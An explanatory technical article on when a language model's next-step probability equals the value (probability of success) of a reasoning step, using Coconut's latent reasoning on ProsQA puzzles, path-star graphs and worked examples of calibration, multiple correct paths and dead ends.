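# Next-step likelihood and value as probability of success: when they are the same quantity and when they differ

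## The two readings of a next-step probability, and where the question arose

When a language model works through a problem in steps, the next-step likelihood is the probability it assigns to a candidate next reasoning step, given the question and the steps so far. People read this probability in two ways. On the plain reading, it is an estimate of how often the step would come next in solutions like the ones the model learned from. On the other, called the "value reading" from here on, it is an estimate of how likely the step is to lead to the right answer. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions that earn reward, call this second quantity value, and a rule that assigns a value to every situation a value function.

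The two readings give the same number in some tasks but differ in others, sometimes by a lot. The question came up in this form with a December 2024 paper from Meta and UC San Diego, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. In it, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a model to predict the text of worked solutions, then called the probabilities it gave to possible next steps the model's implicit value function.

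### The terms, on a small tree

Suppose a puzzle has five facts: Tom is a terpus, Tom is a dumpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every terpus is a lorpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. The task is to show that Tom is a lempus by moving from fact to fact, starting at Tom.

The *state* is the question together with the steps taken so far. In the opening state, the solver can step to terpus or dumpus. None of the facts leads on from dumpus, so the solver gets stuck there. From terpus, it can go to brimpus and then lempus, or to lorpus, where it also gets stuck. The final reward is 1 for reaching lempus and 0 for getting stuck, which is called *binary success*.

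A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each next step in each state. A next-step predictor is a policy because one can draw steps from its probabilities and follow them. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a blueprint for building such systems, uses "policy" for the probability of appending a given step to the reasoning so far. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to terpus and 0.3 to dumpus, then 0.6 to brimpus and 0.4 to lorpus, and always goes from brimpus to lempus.

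The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected final reward from s under a stated policy. With binary success that is simply the probability of succeeding from s. Our model, once at terpus, succeeds with probability 0.6. From the opening state it succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the expected final reward after taking step a in state s and then following a stated policy. Here Q is 0.6 for terpus and 0 for dumpus. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, set up mathematical reasoning by language models on the same terms. Taking a step just adds it to the text, so each step leads to one definite new state, and the only reward is a 1 for a correct final answer. The two kinds of value are then tied together by

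V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s,a),

where π is the policy: the value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

Suppose a different solver takes over after the first step and picks brimpus nine times in ten. The action value of terpus rises to 0.9, even though the facts and the model's first-step likelihood of 0.7 have not changed. A value is always defined relative to the policy that chooses the later steps. One common choice is a policy that chooses every later step as well as possible. The value under that policy is the *optimal value*, written V* for states and Q* for actions. Q* is 1 for terpus and 0 for dumpus.

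The *demonstrator* is whoever or whatever produced the step sequences that the model learns to predict, and mu is its policy. Suppose the training data contain one recorded solution to this puzzle, from Tom to terpus to brimpus to lempus. Then mu gives terpus probability 1 as the next step after Tom.

| First step | Next-step likelihood | Q, model's own policy | Q* | mu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terpus | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
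| dumpus | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The likelihoods add up to 1 because they are the probabilities of rival steps, but action values need not, since a state can offer two excellent steps or none. The table also shows that reading the 0.7 as an estimate of value requires choosing which value it estimates. It is a little high as an estimate of the model's own chance of success after stepping to terpus. It is well below the Q* of 1, as one would expect from a predictor that has not fully worked out the graph. The case for the value reading starts from the agreement between the last two columns.

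### How Coconut learns

A language model normally reasons by writing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the network computes a hidden state, which is a long vector of numbers, and its final layer converts that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model then writes one token, which becomes the next input. Quanta Magazine (2025) explained that converting the hidden state to a token reduces an endless range of continuous values to a choice among some 50,000 tokens in the small model GPT-2.

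Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the conversion for part of the reasoning and feeds the hidden state directly back in as the next input, in place of a written token. A hidden state used this way is called a *latent thought*. It need not correspond to any word, and no one reads it when the system runs normally.

A pre-trained model has not been trained on inputs of this sort, so Hao and colleagues introduced them in stages. Each training example had a question, a written chain of steps and an answer. In stage 0 the model trained on the full written solutions in the usual way. In stage k latent thoughts replaced the first k steps, between two special markers, and the rest of the solution stayed in words. They used two latent thoughts per step for grade-school arithmetic and one for the logic puzzles that matter here. The puzzles have at most six steps, so there were six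 stages after stage 0, with five passes through the data each. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) describes the same schedule for a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. By stage 6 no written steps remain, and the model has to produce the answer from latent thoughts alone.

What the model learns from all this depends on the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Coconut's loss is ordinary cross-entropy: for each token of the recorded text, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Hao and colleagues left out the question and the latent thoughts and counted only the written text after them. At stage k the loss on one example is therefore

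L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | question, z₁, …, zₖ, earlier written tokens),

where the z's are latent thoughts and the sum runs over the remaining written tokens xₜ. For Tom's puzzle at stage 1, the model receives the question, produces one latent thought, and then has to predict "Every terpus is a brimpus", "Every brimpus is a lempus" and the answer. If it gives terpus a probability of 0.7 in the slot after the first "Every", that slot costs it −ln 0.7, about 0.36. Had it given terpus 0.99, the cost would have been about 0.01. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on mobile agents that adapts the method, writes the objective out formally and confirms both ends of the schedule: stage 0 is standard next-token training on the whole sequence, and the last stage leaves only the final answer as visible supervision.

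The latent thoughts are trained indirectly. The whole computation is differentiable, so the error on the written text propagates back through the vectors that preceded it. Hao and colleagues stress that this trains a latent thought to carry whatever helps predict the following steps, rather than to compress the step it replaced.

Coconut's training has no value target. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, train a *value-based process verifier*, a second model that scores partial solutions. To label a given step, they have a language model finish the solution several times from there and compute the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. The verifier learns to output that fraction. These labels take a lot of computation and are noisy. With N attempts their variance is V(1 − V)/N, where V is the state's true value, so eight attempts from a state with a true value of one half give a standard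 deviation of about 0.18. Coconut's training doesn't use repeated attempts, success counts, or wrong solutions labeled with low scores, and it includes the correct answer only as more text to predict.

### The puzzles

Hao and colleagues drew their evidence for a value function from ProsQA, a set of puzzles they built. An existing set, ProntoQA, had only small distracting branches, and they wanted problems that require looking ahead. Every ProsQA question has the form "Is X an A or a B?", where X is a named individual and A and B are made-up categories. The list of facts before the question forms a directed graph in which individuals and categories are nodes, each "is a" is an arrow, and no chain of arrows loops back. There is a path from X to the right answer and none from X to the wrong one.

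A program grows each graph at random, one node at a time. It draws arrows into each new node from existing nodes, favouring deeper ones so that solutions are longer. It sometimes prevents a new node from descending from X, and sometimes from descending from a second starting point. This keeps two groups of nodes separate, and the wrong answer comes from the group that X cannot reach. The wrong answer is at the end of a chain, like the right one, so a solver cannot find the right answer just by checking which category has facts leading to it. The program also puts the two options in random order.

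An average puzzle has 23 nodes and 36 arrows. The shortest path from X to the answer averages 3.8 steps, and there is often more than one path of that length. There are 17,886 puzzles for training and 500 for testing, each with one recorded solution.

Tom's puzzle above is a shortened version of a real item. The original has 23 facts, and its question is "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" Several of the facts are about two other individuals, Alex and Davis, and one can reach scrompus by starting from them. The recorded solution has three steps: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. A solver starting from Tom can't tell from the wording whether "Tom is a terpus" or "Tom is a dumpus" is the good step, so it has to follow the facts further.

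This is hard for a small model that writes out its steps. A GPT-2 trained on the full written solutions answered 77.5% of the test puzzles correctly, hardly better than one trained to answer with no reasoning (76.7%). Coconut got 97.0%. Hao and colleagues used next-step probabilities to study how the latent thoughts produced this result.

### Reading a number off each node

A latent thought is a vector, so a step can't be read from it directly. But Coconut can switch back to generating text, and the first text it generates shows something about the point its reasoning has reached.

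1. Give the model a question and let it run for k latent thoughts.
2. Insert the marker that closes the latent stretch, which forces the model to go on in words.
3. The next sentence will have the form "Every [A] is a [B]". For each category that could fill the first slot, look up the probability of its first token, then of its second token given the first, and so on.
4. Multiply these probabilities together. The product is the number for that category.

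The token probabilities are multiplied because an invented word such as "lempus" usually takes more than one token. If the model gave 0.4 to the first token of a two-token word and 0.8 to the second, the word would score 0.32.

The readout works at every k only if the model can resume writing from any point in the solution, but after the standard schedule the model tends to forget the earlier stages. For this analysis, Hao and colleagues therefore changed the schedule to keep mixing in examples from other stages, with probability 0.3. They report that the model performed about as well as with the standard schedule.

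After one latent thought, the model is about to write the second step of the solution, which begins where the first step ended. In Tom's puzzle, the recorded word in the first slot of that step is "terpus". The numbers after one thought therefore apply to the categories one arrow away from the named individual, and the numbers after two thoughts apply to those two arrows away. The training loss also acted on this slot, since at stage 1 it penalized the model for any probability it failed to put on the recorded word there. The readout is therefore a next-step likelihood in the strict sense, taken in a state where the steps so far are vectors.

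In the paper's worked example, Alex belongs to four categories, and the right answer is "bompus". After one latent thought, the model gave "lempus" a probability of 0.33, "grimpus" 0.32, "zhorpus" 0.16 and "sterpus" 0.01. The remaining 0.18 went to words that were not among Alex's categories. After two latent thoughts, most of the probability was on a single node, "rorpus", which is a child of "grimpus", the second most likely word after the first thought.

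The written outputs on the same puzzle are consistent with this. When Hao and colleagues made Coconut start writing after one thought, it followed a path to an irrelevant category, but after two thoughts it answered correctly. The model that wrote out all its steps reached a dead end and then made up a fact, "Every yumpus is a rempus", to get out of it. Accuracy across the whole test set also rose as more of the reasoning took place in latent thoughts, and made-up facts and wrong destinations became rarer.

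Hao and colleagues also checked how concentrated the probabilities were across the test set by adding up the shares of the top one, top two and top three candidates in each puzzle. The second and third candidates contributed a good deal after the first thought, but less after the second. The researchers took this as a sign of something like breadth-first search, which explores all the branches at one depth before going deeper, except that the model would weight the branches and drop the poor ones along the way.

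The last result relates how well the model tells correct nodes from incorrect ones to their *height*, which is a node's distance from an endpoint of the graph, where no more arrows lead on. (In the paper's text this is the nearest endpoint; in a figure caption it is the farthest.) Sterpus is an endpoint but not the category in question, so it must be wrong, and the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The model split most of its probability between lempus and grimpus, which both have a height of 2, more than the other two candidates. The same pattern held across the test set, where correct nodes near the end of the graph got high probabilities and incorrect ones got low probabilities, but the gap shrank farther from the end. On this account, latent reasoning helps because it delays the choice until the candidates are closer to the end, where telling them apart takes less looking ahead.

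Both an estimator of success with limited foresight and a predictor of recorded solutions would show this pattern. Recorded solutions never go through a dead end, and a dead end is easier to spot when it is one fact away than when it is three. The height result is good evidence that the model's probabilities reflect the structure of the graph, but it does little to settle which description fits them better.

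### A value function by name

Hao and colleagues chose the second description. They first write, tentatively, that the probability distribution "can be viewed as the model's implicit value function", one that estimates each node's potential to reach the target. In the next part of their analysis, they refer to it without qualification as "the value function defined earlier". In the introduction, they already describe the model as eliminating wrong paths "guided by some implicit value functions", and they note that no one explicitly trained it to search this way.

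Another name was available for this quantity. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026), which deals with programs that search a tree of possible reasoning steps, also scores a step by the product of its token probabilities, but it counts the negative logarithm of that product towards the *cost* of the path from the start to the current node. Classical search keeps this cost separate from the heuristic, which estimates how far there is still to go. A value function belongs with the heuristic, since it also concerns what is to come. The same product has therefore been used both to measure the path already taken and to predict what follows.

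Researchers, including Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, have since disputed what Coconut's latent thoughts do. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) still tracks the probabilities of candidate nodes from one latent thought to the next on the same puzzles. We can ask whether to call such a probability a value without taking a side in that dispute. The model was trained on recorded solutions, so the 0.33 on "lempus" is its estimate of the probability that the next written step begins with that word. If someone calls the 0.33 a value, what can a reader conclude that doesn't already follow from calling it a predicted next step?

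## Why the readings coincide when exactly one next step is correct

When exactly one next step is correct, the next-step likelihood equals the optimal value, so calling it a value adds nothing. The argument for this needs six premises.

1. Success is binary.
2. Steps have deterministic results. Taking a given step in a given state always leads to the same next state.
3. Exactly one next step can lead to success. After any other step, no choice of later steps reaches the right answer.
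4. The training data always show that step, so mu gives it probability 1.
5. The model is calibrated. Of the steps to which it gives a probability of 0.3, 30% turn out to be the recorded ones.
6. The state lies on the correct path, so no earlier step has already ruled out success.

Tom's shortened puzzle fits the premises about the task because only one step works at each point, first terpus, then brimpus, then lempus. ProsQA as a whole fits the single-path premise only roughly, since Hao and colleagues report an average of 1.6 shortest paths per puzzle, although two paths can share a first step.

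### When the model knows the whole graph

Let c be the correct step. Because steps are deterministic and success is binary, a perfect solver either always succeeds or always fails after a given step. Q*(s,c) is therefore 1, and Q* is 0 for every other step. If steps were not deterministic and c worked only 80% of the time, its Q* would be 0.8, even though the demonstrations could still show c every time.

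The training loss at this point is −log p(c), which is smallest when p(c) = 1. A model that has worked out the graph can reach that minimum, and then for every step a

p(a|s) = mu(a|s) = Q*(s,a).

The equality holds only when the state is on the correct path. Once a solver has reached a dead end, Q* is 0 for every possible next step, but the likelihoods of those steps still add up to 1.

### When the model knows only part of it

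A real model usually hasn't worked out the whole graph. Let I stand for what it has worked out by the time it makes its prediction, for example that the named individual belongs to four categories and that one of them looks promising. Many different puzzles would leave the model with the same I. Among those puzzles, let q(a) be the share in which step a is the recorded one. The model's average loss on them is

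−Σₐ q(a) log p(a),

which is smallest when p(a) = q(a) for every a. This is why training on recorded steps pushes a model towards calibration.

The recorded step is always the correct one, so q(a) is also the probability that a is correct, given I. This is the model's *credence* that a is the correct step. Since Q* is 1 for the correct step and 0 for the others,

E[Q*(s,a) | I] = 1 · P(a is correct | I) + 0 · P(a is not correct | I) = p(a|s).

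The likelihood of a step is the expected optimal value of that step, given what the model has worked out.

Suppose the model gives four candidates probabilities of 0.33, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15. In 100 puzzles that the model can't distinguish from this one, the first candidate is correct in about 33. A perfect solver that took over after the first candidate would succeed in those 33 and fail in the other 67, for an average reward of 0.33. The same goes for the other three candidates. These rewards are averages over the 100 puzzles, and in any single puzzle one candidate has a Q* of 1 and the rest have a Q* of 0.

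It is also an average of *optimal* values, which differ from the model's own chances of success. If the model samples a step from its four probabilities, it picks the correct one with probability 0.33² + 0.30² + 0.22² + 0.15², or about 0.27. If it always takes the top candidate, it is right 33% of the time. Later mistakes lower both figures. If the model finishes correctly 90% of the time after a correct first step, its own action value for the first candidate averages 0.33 × 0.9, or about 0.30.

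### What the two lists add up to

While likelihoods always add up to 1, the optimal values in a state add up, with binary success and deterministic steps, to the number of steps that can lead to success. Call that number N. Taking expectations,

Σₐ E[Q*(s,a) | I] = E[N | I].

The likelihoods and values can therefore match only when the expected number of correct next steps is 1. If the model assigns a value of 1 to two of its four candidates and 0 to the others, the values add up to 2, so they can't equal the likelihoods, which add up to 1.

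For the likelihoods to equal the values, their totals must match, but matching totals are not enough. If a model swapped the 0.33 and the 0.15 in the example, its likelihoods would still add up to 1, but two of them would be wrong as estimates of value.

### True by construction

The derivation uses only facts about the task, the choice of training target and the assumption that the model has learned that target well. It doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its probabilities, and in this sense the value reading is true by construction. The equality holds whether the model searches forward from Tom or traces arrows back from lempus.

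The two readings coincide even for a predictor that ignores the arrows beyond the first layer. Suppose there are four candidates, each equally likely to be the correct one. A predictor that gives each one 0.25 is calibrated, and 0.25 is also the expected Q* of each candidate given only the four names. So a match between likelihoods and optimal values in such a task shows that the premises hold there, but gives no evidence about whether the model evaluates nodes.

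A defender of the value reading can reasonably reply that an uninformed predictor is right only a quarter of the time, so a model that puts 0.99 on the correct step in one new puzzle after another must be using information about the puzzle. A step is correct because the target can be reached from it, so a model that predicts well must have computed which nodes reach the target. On this view, the model is trained only to predict the next step, but it can do that well only by computing what a value function computes.

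The reply rests on the assumption that a model has no easier way to predict the recorded step, but researchers have found easier ways in very similar tasks.

### Guessing the first step and looking up the rest

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple planning task on path-star graphs, in which d arms of equal length lead out of a start node. The model receives the graph's directed edges in random order, followed by the start node and a goal node at the far end of one arm, and must write out the nodes from start to goal. The arms meet only at the start node, so exactly one first step is correct, and the recorded solution always takes it. Nodes are numbered randomly in every graph, so a node's number doesn't indicate which arm it is on.

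Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a recurrent network called Mamba on 200,000 of these graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, the models wrote the correct path about as often as they would have by choosing an arm at random. They succeeded 48% to 50% of the time with two arms, 19% to 20% with five, and 8% to 10% with ten.

The cause was the standard training method, teacher forcing, in which a model predicts each node after seeing the recorded nodes before it. From the second node on, the model can find the arrow that begins at the current node and copy the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The copying rule doesn't use the goal. To check that the models had learned it, the researchers started them from a randomly chosen first node. On graphs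 with up to ten arms, the models followed that node's arm to its end 96% to 100% of the time, whether or not the goal was there.

For a model that guesses evenly among five first nodes and looks up the rest, the numbers compare as follows.

| Current node | Candidate | Likelihood | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First node of the goal's arm | 0.2 | 1 |
| Start | First node of any other arm | 0.2 | 0 |
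| On the goal's arm | Next node outward | about 1 | 1 |
| On another arm | Next node outward | about 1 | 0 |

On the arm that leads to the goal, the likelihood equals Q* at every step after the first, and the model produces this likelihood by copying. Copying gives the same likelihood on a wrong arm, where Q* is 0. Training never includes a wrong arm, so the training loss after the first step doesn't show whether the model only copies or also identifies the arm that leads to the goal.

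A model can also predict most nodes correctly without determining which arm contains the goal. With two arms of 19 nodes each, a model that guesses the first node and looks up the other 18 would predict about 97% of the recorded nodes correctly.

The value reading also fits the guess at the start. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports that models that fail at this task learn a uniform distribution over the first nodes. With five arms, each first node is correct one time in five, so a probability of 0.2 is both calibrated and equal to the expected Q* given what the model has worked out. The value reading therefore holds even though the model has computed nothing about which arm reaches the goal.

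### What later work changed

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the failure on next-token training and suspected that it would extend to harder planning problems. Later results support part of this. The first node is hard because, to produce one number, the model must find the goal in the list of arrows, recognize the goal's arm and follow the arrows back to the centre, as *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) explains. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path in reverse, so that each node had only one possible successor, both transformers scored above 99% on graphs with up to ten arms.

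Changing the training objective helps as well. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a next-token model again stayed at 1/d on new graphs even though its training loss converged. Several diffusion models, which can fill in a sequence out of order, reached nearly perfect accuracy. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success from training a model to predict several tokens ahead, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy from training a model to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the original failure to optimization, because a transformer can learn the solution under a modified objective.

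Frydenlund showed that the broader claim against next-token training was too strong. Small changes to the task let ordinary next-token models learn it on small graphs, though none of the methods worked well as the graphs grew. One change hid or replaced some of the earlier path nodes during training, which made the copying rule unreliable. Another placed the goal at a random point along the arm instead of always at the end, so training also included short, easy versions of the problem. Models learned the task with this second change even though it left the copying rule fully available. Frydenlund concluded that the original training had lacked examples of smaller parts of the problem, and that blocking the copying rule was unnecessary.

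In another experiment, Frydenlund had some models match each arm's first node with its last before answering. They usually got the first nodes right but couldn't connect them to the ends of their arms, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. Frydenlund took this as a sign that the hard part is piecing an arm together, rather than choosing between arms.

So the defender's reply holds in a limited form. A model that reliably names the correct first node of a new path-star graph must have used the connection between that node and the goal, because nothing else in the input identifies the node. But it can do this by tracing one arm back from the goal to its first node, without scoring any of the other arms.

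### Cues in how the puzzles are made

Path-star graphs are perfectly symmetrical, so the arms contain no hints about which first step is right. ProsQA graphs are less regular. In Tom's full 23-fact puzzle, four facts begin "Every terpus is" and none begins "Every dumpus is", so a solver can choose the right first step just by counting.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that every puzzle in the older set, ProntoQA, can be solved by always moving to the child node that has the most children of its own. They suggest that a model could exploit this, but they don't show that models do.

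Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, tested directly for a similar cue. They trained five versions of a small four-layer network from scratch on 400,000 ProsQA-style puzzles with solutions of three to six steps. Because of how ProsQA builds its graphs, the correct first step tends to have fewer incoming and more outgoing arrows than the alternatives. Cheng and Zhang made matched pairs of puzzles in which this cue pointed to the correct first step in one puzzle and to a wrong first step in the other.

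The version trained to write out the steps was strongly affected. It tended to choose the node with the favourable arrow counts, and its final answers changed accordingly. It scored well on puzzles of the length it was trained on, but did worst of the five on puzzles with seven to twelve steps.

Two versions that reasoned in latent thoughts were barely affected by the cue, and their hidden states tracked which nodes could be reached from the start after more and more steps. These two searched the graph even though they had trained only on questions and answers, with no recorded steps. The model trained to predict reasoning steps used a shortcut. Good next-step prediction on ProsQA-style graphs therefore doesn't require a search, but these are tiny networks on an artificial task, so they don't show what large models do. Fine-tuned Coconut models may use shortcuts too, since Cui, Dai and colleagues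 (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, found that removing the latent thoughts hardly changed their accuracy on ProsQA.

Next-step likelihood and value remain equal when the model relies on a cue of this kind. Suppose the node with the favourable counts is correct in 80% of two-way choices. A model that gives it a probability of 0.8 is calibrated, and 0.8 is also the node's expected Q* given the counts. Testing whether the model does more than count requires breaking the link between the cue and the answer, as Cheng and Zhang did.

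### When calibration fails

Given the other premises, calibration and the equality are the same condition. A likelihood of 0.33 is calibrated if a third of the steps that receive it are the recorded ones. It is accurate as an estimate of optimal value if a third of those steps can reach the answer. Because the recorded steps are the ones that can reach the answer, a model that is overconfident about the next step is overconfident about value by the same amount. A calibration test therefore can't be evidence for one reading over the other.

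Calibration can fail when a model memorizes. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models fit their training graphs perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. Their results give accuracy, not confidence, but a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one first node may well do the same on new graphs. Suppose it puts 0.96 on one of five arms and 0.01 on each of the others, and is right one time in five. The expected Q* of the arm it ranks first is 0.2, so the likelihood is too high by 0.76. The average loss on the first node is about 3.7, compared with 1.6 for equal probabilities. Frydenlund avoided this overfitting by generating new graphs throughout training.

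A change in the puzzles can have the same effect. If a model has learned to give 0.8 to the node with the favourable arrow counts, and is then run on puzzles where that node is correct only 20% of the time, the 0.8 is wrong both as a prediction and as a value.

Calibration also depends on how the probabilities are read out. Users often sample from language models at a *temperature* below 1, which makes likely options more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so 0.33, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15 become about 0.40, 0.33, 0.18 and 0.08. The order of the candidates is unchanged, so a search that uses the probabilities only to choose which candidate to try first would work as before. But if the original probabilities equalled the expected optimal values, the new ones don't.

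In Hao and colleagues' worked example, the probabilities and optimal values differ even with the temperature unchanged. The probabilities of Alex's four categories add up to only 0.82, but their optimal values add up to at least 1 because at least one category must lead to the answer.

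## Several correct paths, and positions with none

A model that predicts recorded steps divides its probability between two correct next steps, because each recorded solution can show only one of them, but one step being correct doesn't lower the other's value.

Suppose a state has two children, A and B, and both lead to the target. If half of the recorded solutions go through A and half through B, a calibrated model assigns each a probability of 0.5. A perfect solver succeeds after either one, so Q* is 1 for both. With ten equally common correct children, each would get a probability of 0.1 and still have a Q* of 1. Someone who mistook that 0.1 for a value would think the step fails nine times out of ten.

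One inequality survives. If every recorded step is a correct one, a step can't be recorded more often than it is correct. For a calibrated model in a state that the data cover, this gives

p(a|s) ≤ E[Q*(s,a) | I],

where I is again what the model has worked out. The inequality holds even if the demonstrators prefer some correct steps to others. So a likelihood of 0.9 guarantees an expected optimal value of at least 0.9, but a likelihood of 0.05 is compatible with any value from 0.05 to 1.

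### When the order reverses

Next-step likelihood can rank correct steps above incorrect ones even when it doesn't equal their value. This ranking holds if the model has full information about the graph and the data include each correct step some of the time, because correct steps then get positive probability and incorrect steps get zero. The ranking can fail when the model is uncertain.

Suppose there are three candidate next steps, A, B and C, and the model can't distinguish two kinds of puzzle. In 40% of the puzzles, only A is correct. In the other 60%, only B and C are correct. For each puzzle, the data contain one correct step chosen at random.

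| Step | Likelihood | Expected Q* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 × ½ = 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 × ½ = 0.3 | 0.6 |

A is the most likely step but has the lowest value. If a perfect solver takes over after the first step, choosing A succeeds 40% of the time and choosing B succeeds 60% of the time. Even sampling the first step from the model's probabilities is better than always choosing A, because it succeeds 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.52).

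Rescaling doesn't fix this. The expected number of correct steps is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6, and multiplying the likelihoods by 1.6 gives 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. The total is now right, but A still comes first. The reason is that, with N correct steps in a puzzle and one recorded at random,

p(a|s) = E[(1/N) · 1{a is correct} | I],

so a puzzle in which a step is correct counts for less if other steps are correct there too. If N is the same in all the puzzles that the model can't tell apart, every likelihood is the value divided by N and the ranking is safe.

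### Counting successful completions

The data could instead be uniform over complete solutions. Let S(s) be the number of successful ways to finish from state s, and S(s,a) the number of those that begin with step a. Each is equally likely to be the recorded one, so for a model that has learned the data perfectly

p(a|s) = S(s,a) / S(s).

The likelihood of a step from position s is the share of successful completions from s that begin with that step. When we multiply the likelihoods along a successful path, the intermediate counts cancel, so each successful path has probability 1/S(s), where S(s) is the number of successful completions from s.

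Suppose A and B each lead to four leaves. Two leaves are successful under A and one is successful under B. A random walker is a solver that chooses among the leaves with equal probability.

| Step | Likelihood | Random walker's success rate | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

The likelihoods have the same two-to-one ratio as the random walker's success rates, which are its action values, only because A and B have the same number of leaves. If A had sixteen leaves, still with two successful ones, the likelihoods would stay at 2/3 and 1/3, but the walker's success rate after A would fall to 1/8, below its rate after B.

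If the data had recorded a correct *step* chosen at random, A and B would each have received 0.5. This changes only the rule for choosing what to record, not the puzzle or its optimal values.

### Dead ends

A dead end has no successful completions, so the formula above becomes zero divided by zero. The model's next-step probabilities still add up to 1 there, although every Q* is 0. Demonstrations that always succeed never reach a dead end, so the model has no examples from which to learn those probabilities.

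The probabilities alone therefore can't show that a position is lost. Suppose a model gives each of three possible steps a probability of one third. All three might be correct and equally common in the data, one might be correct but the model hasn't learned which, or none might be correct. The optimal values of the three steps add up to 3, 1 and 0 in these cases. A high probability for one step doesn't show that the position can still be solved, either. In a dead-end branch with a single arrow leading onward, a model that has learned to follow arrows gives that arrow a probability near 1, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's models did when placed on the wrong arm of a path-star graph.

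The last stage of a language model's computation, called softmax, can remove the difference between a position with several correct steps and one with none. The model first produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each option. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 1 and 1 give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and so do scores of 0 and 0. If the scores were action values, 1 and 1 would describe two winning steps, and 0 and 0 would describe two losing ones.

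A model could learn to flag dead ends if its training data included solutions in which a dead end is followed by a statement that the solver is stuck. The probability the model gives that statement would then indicate whether a position is a dead end. ProsQA's recorded solutions contain no such statements.

### What ProsQA's solutions leave out

ProsQA puzzles have an average of 1.6 shortest paths. If none had more than two, 60% of the puzzles would have two. This doesn't show how often a model has to split its probability at a particular step, because the two paths may share their first step and separate later. The average also leaves out longer paths that reach the answer.

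In the full version of Tom's puzzle, terpus has more than one correct next step. It leads to brimpus, gerpus, fompus and lorpus, and the recorded solution goes from terpus to brimpus to lempus. But every gerpus is also a brimpus, so a solver can instead go from terpus to gerpus to brimpus and reach lempus one step later.

| Step after terpus | Share of recorded solutions | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| brimpus | 1 | 1 |
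| gerpus | 0 | 1 |
| fompus | 0 | 0 |
| lorpus | 0 | 0 |

The final reward doesn't depend on the length of the path, so gerpus has the same value as brimpus. But a model that perfectly predicts the shortest solutions gives gerpus a probability near 0, the same as fompus, which can't lead to lempus. The single-path premise holds at Tom's first step, because dumpus leads nowhere, but it fails at the second.

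Hao and colleagues used the word "correct" in two ways. In their analysis of node height, a correct node is any node that can lead to the target, including gerpus. When they graded written solutions, they counted only the shortest paths as a "correct path" and put valid detours in a separate category, "longer path". Interpreting next-step likelihood as value requires the broader sense, but a model trained on shortest solutions learns the narrower one.

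Hao and colleagues describe how they build the graph and question for each puzzle, but give no rule for choosing among equally short solutions. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), a theoretical and experimental study of Coconut, says the training data always presents the optimal path. That rules out detours like the one through gerpus, but doesn't establish which path is presented when several are equally short.

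The rule for breaking ties between two equally good steps affects their likelihoods but not Q*, which is 1 for both. If the program chooses at random, a well-trained model splits its probability evenly. The split is also even if the program always takes the path that comes first in its internal numbering of the nodes, because a model given only invented names can't predict the choice. If the rule depended on the order of the facts in the question, a model could learn it and put nearly all its probability on one of the two steps.

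This makes some of Coconut's numbers hard to interpret. After one latent thought, the model assigned 0.33 and 0.32 to two of Alex's categories. The split may reflect uncertainty about which one was correct, or both may have been correct steps that shared the probability.

### Learning paths through one graph

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied how probability splits in a simpler setting. They trained transformers on paths through a single directed graph and tested them on new pairs of nodes from the same graph. Each training sequence contained a start node, a target node and a path between them. Because the graph stays the same, the model can store it in its weights, unlike in ProsQA, where every question comes with its own graph.

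Their ideal solver chooses at random among the nodes that have an arrow from the current node and can reach the target. They proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can imitate this solver. If C nodes qualify, the transformer's output approaches 1/C for each of them, although Q* is 1 for all of them. This hand-built network stores exactly which nodes can reach which targets, so it has the information a value function needs, but its next-step probabilities are still not the values.

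A trained network learns less than this. In the simplified model that Wang and colleagues analyzed, a candidate node's score is the sum of two learned numbers. One depends on the current node and the candidate, and the other on the target and the candidate. Training raises the first number for arrows that appear in the data, relative to arrows that don't. It raises the second for candidates that have appeared after the first node on a training path to that target. The model doesn't combine facts from separate paths, so if the data contain 1 → 2 → 3 and, separately, 3 → 4 → 5, it never learns that node 2 can lead to node 5.

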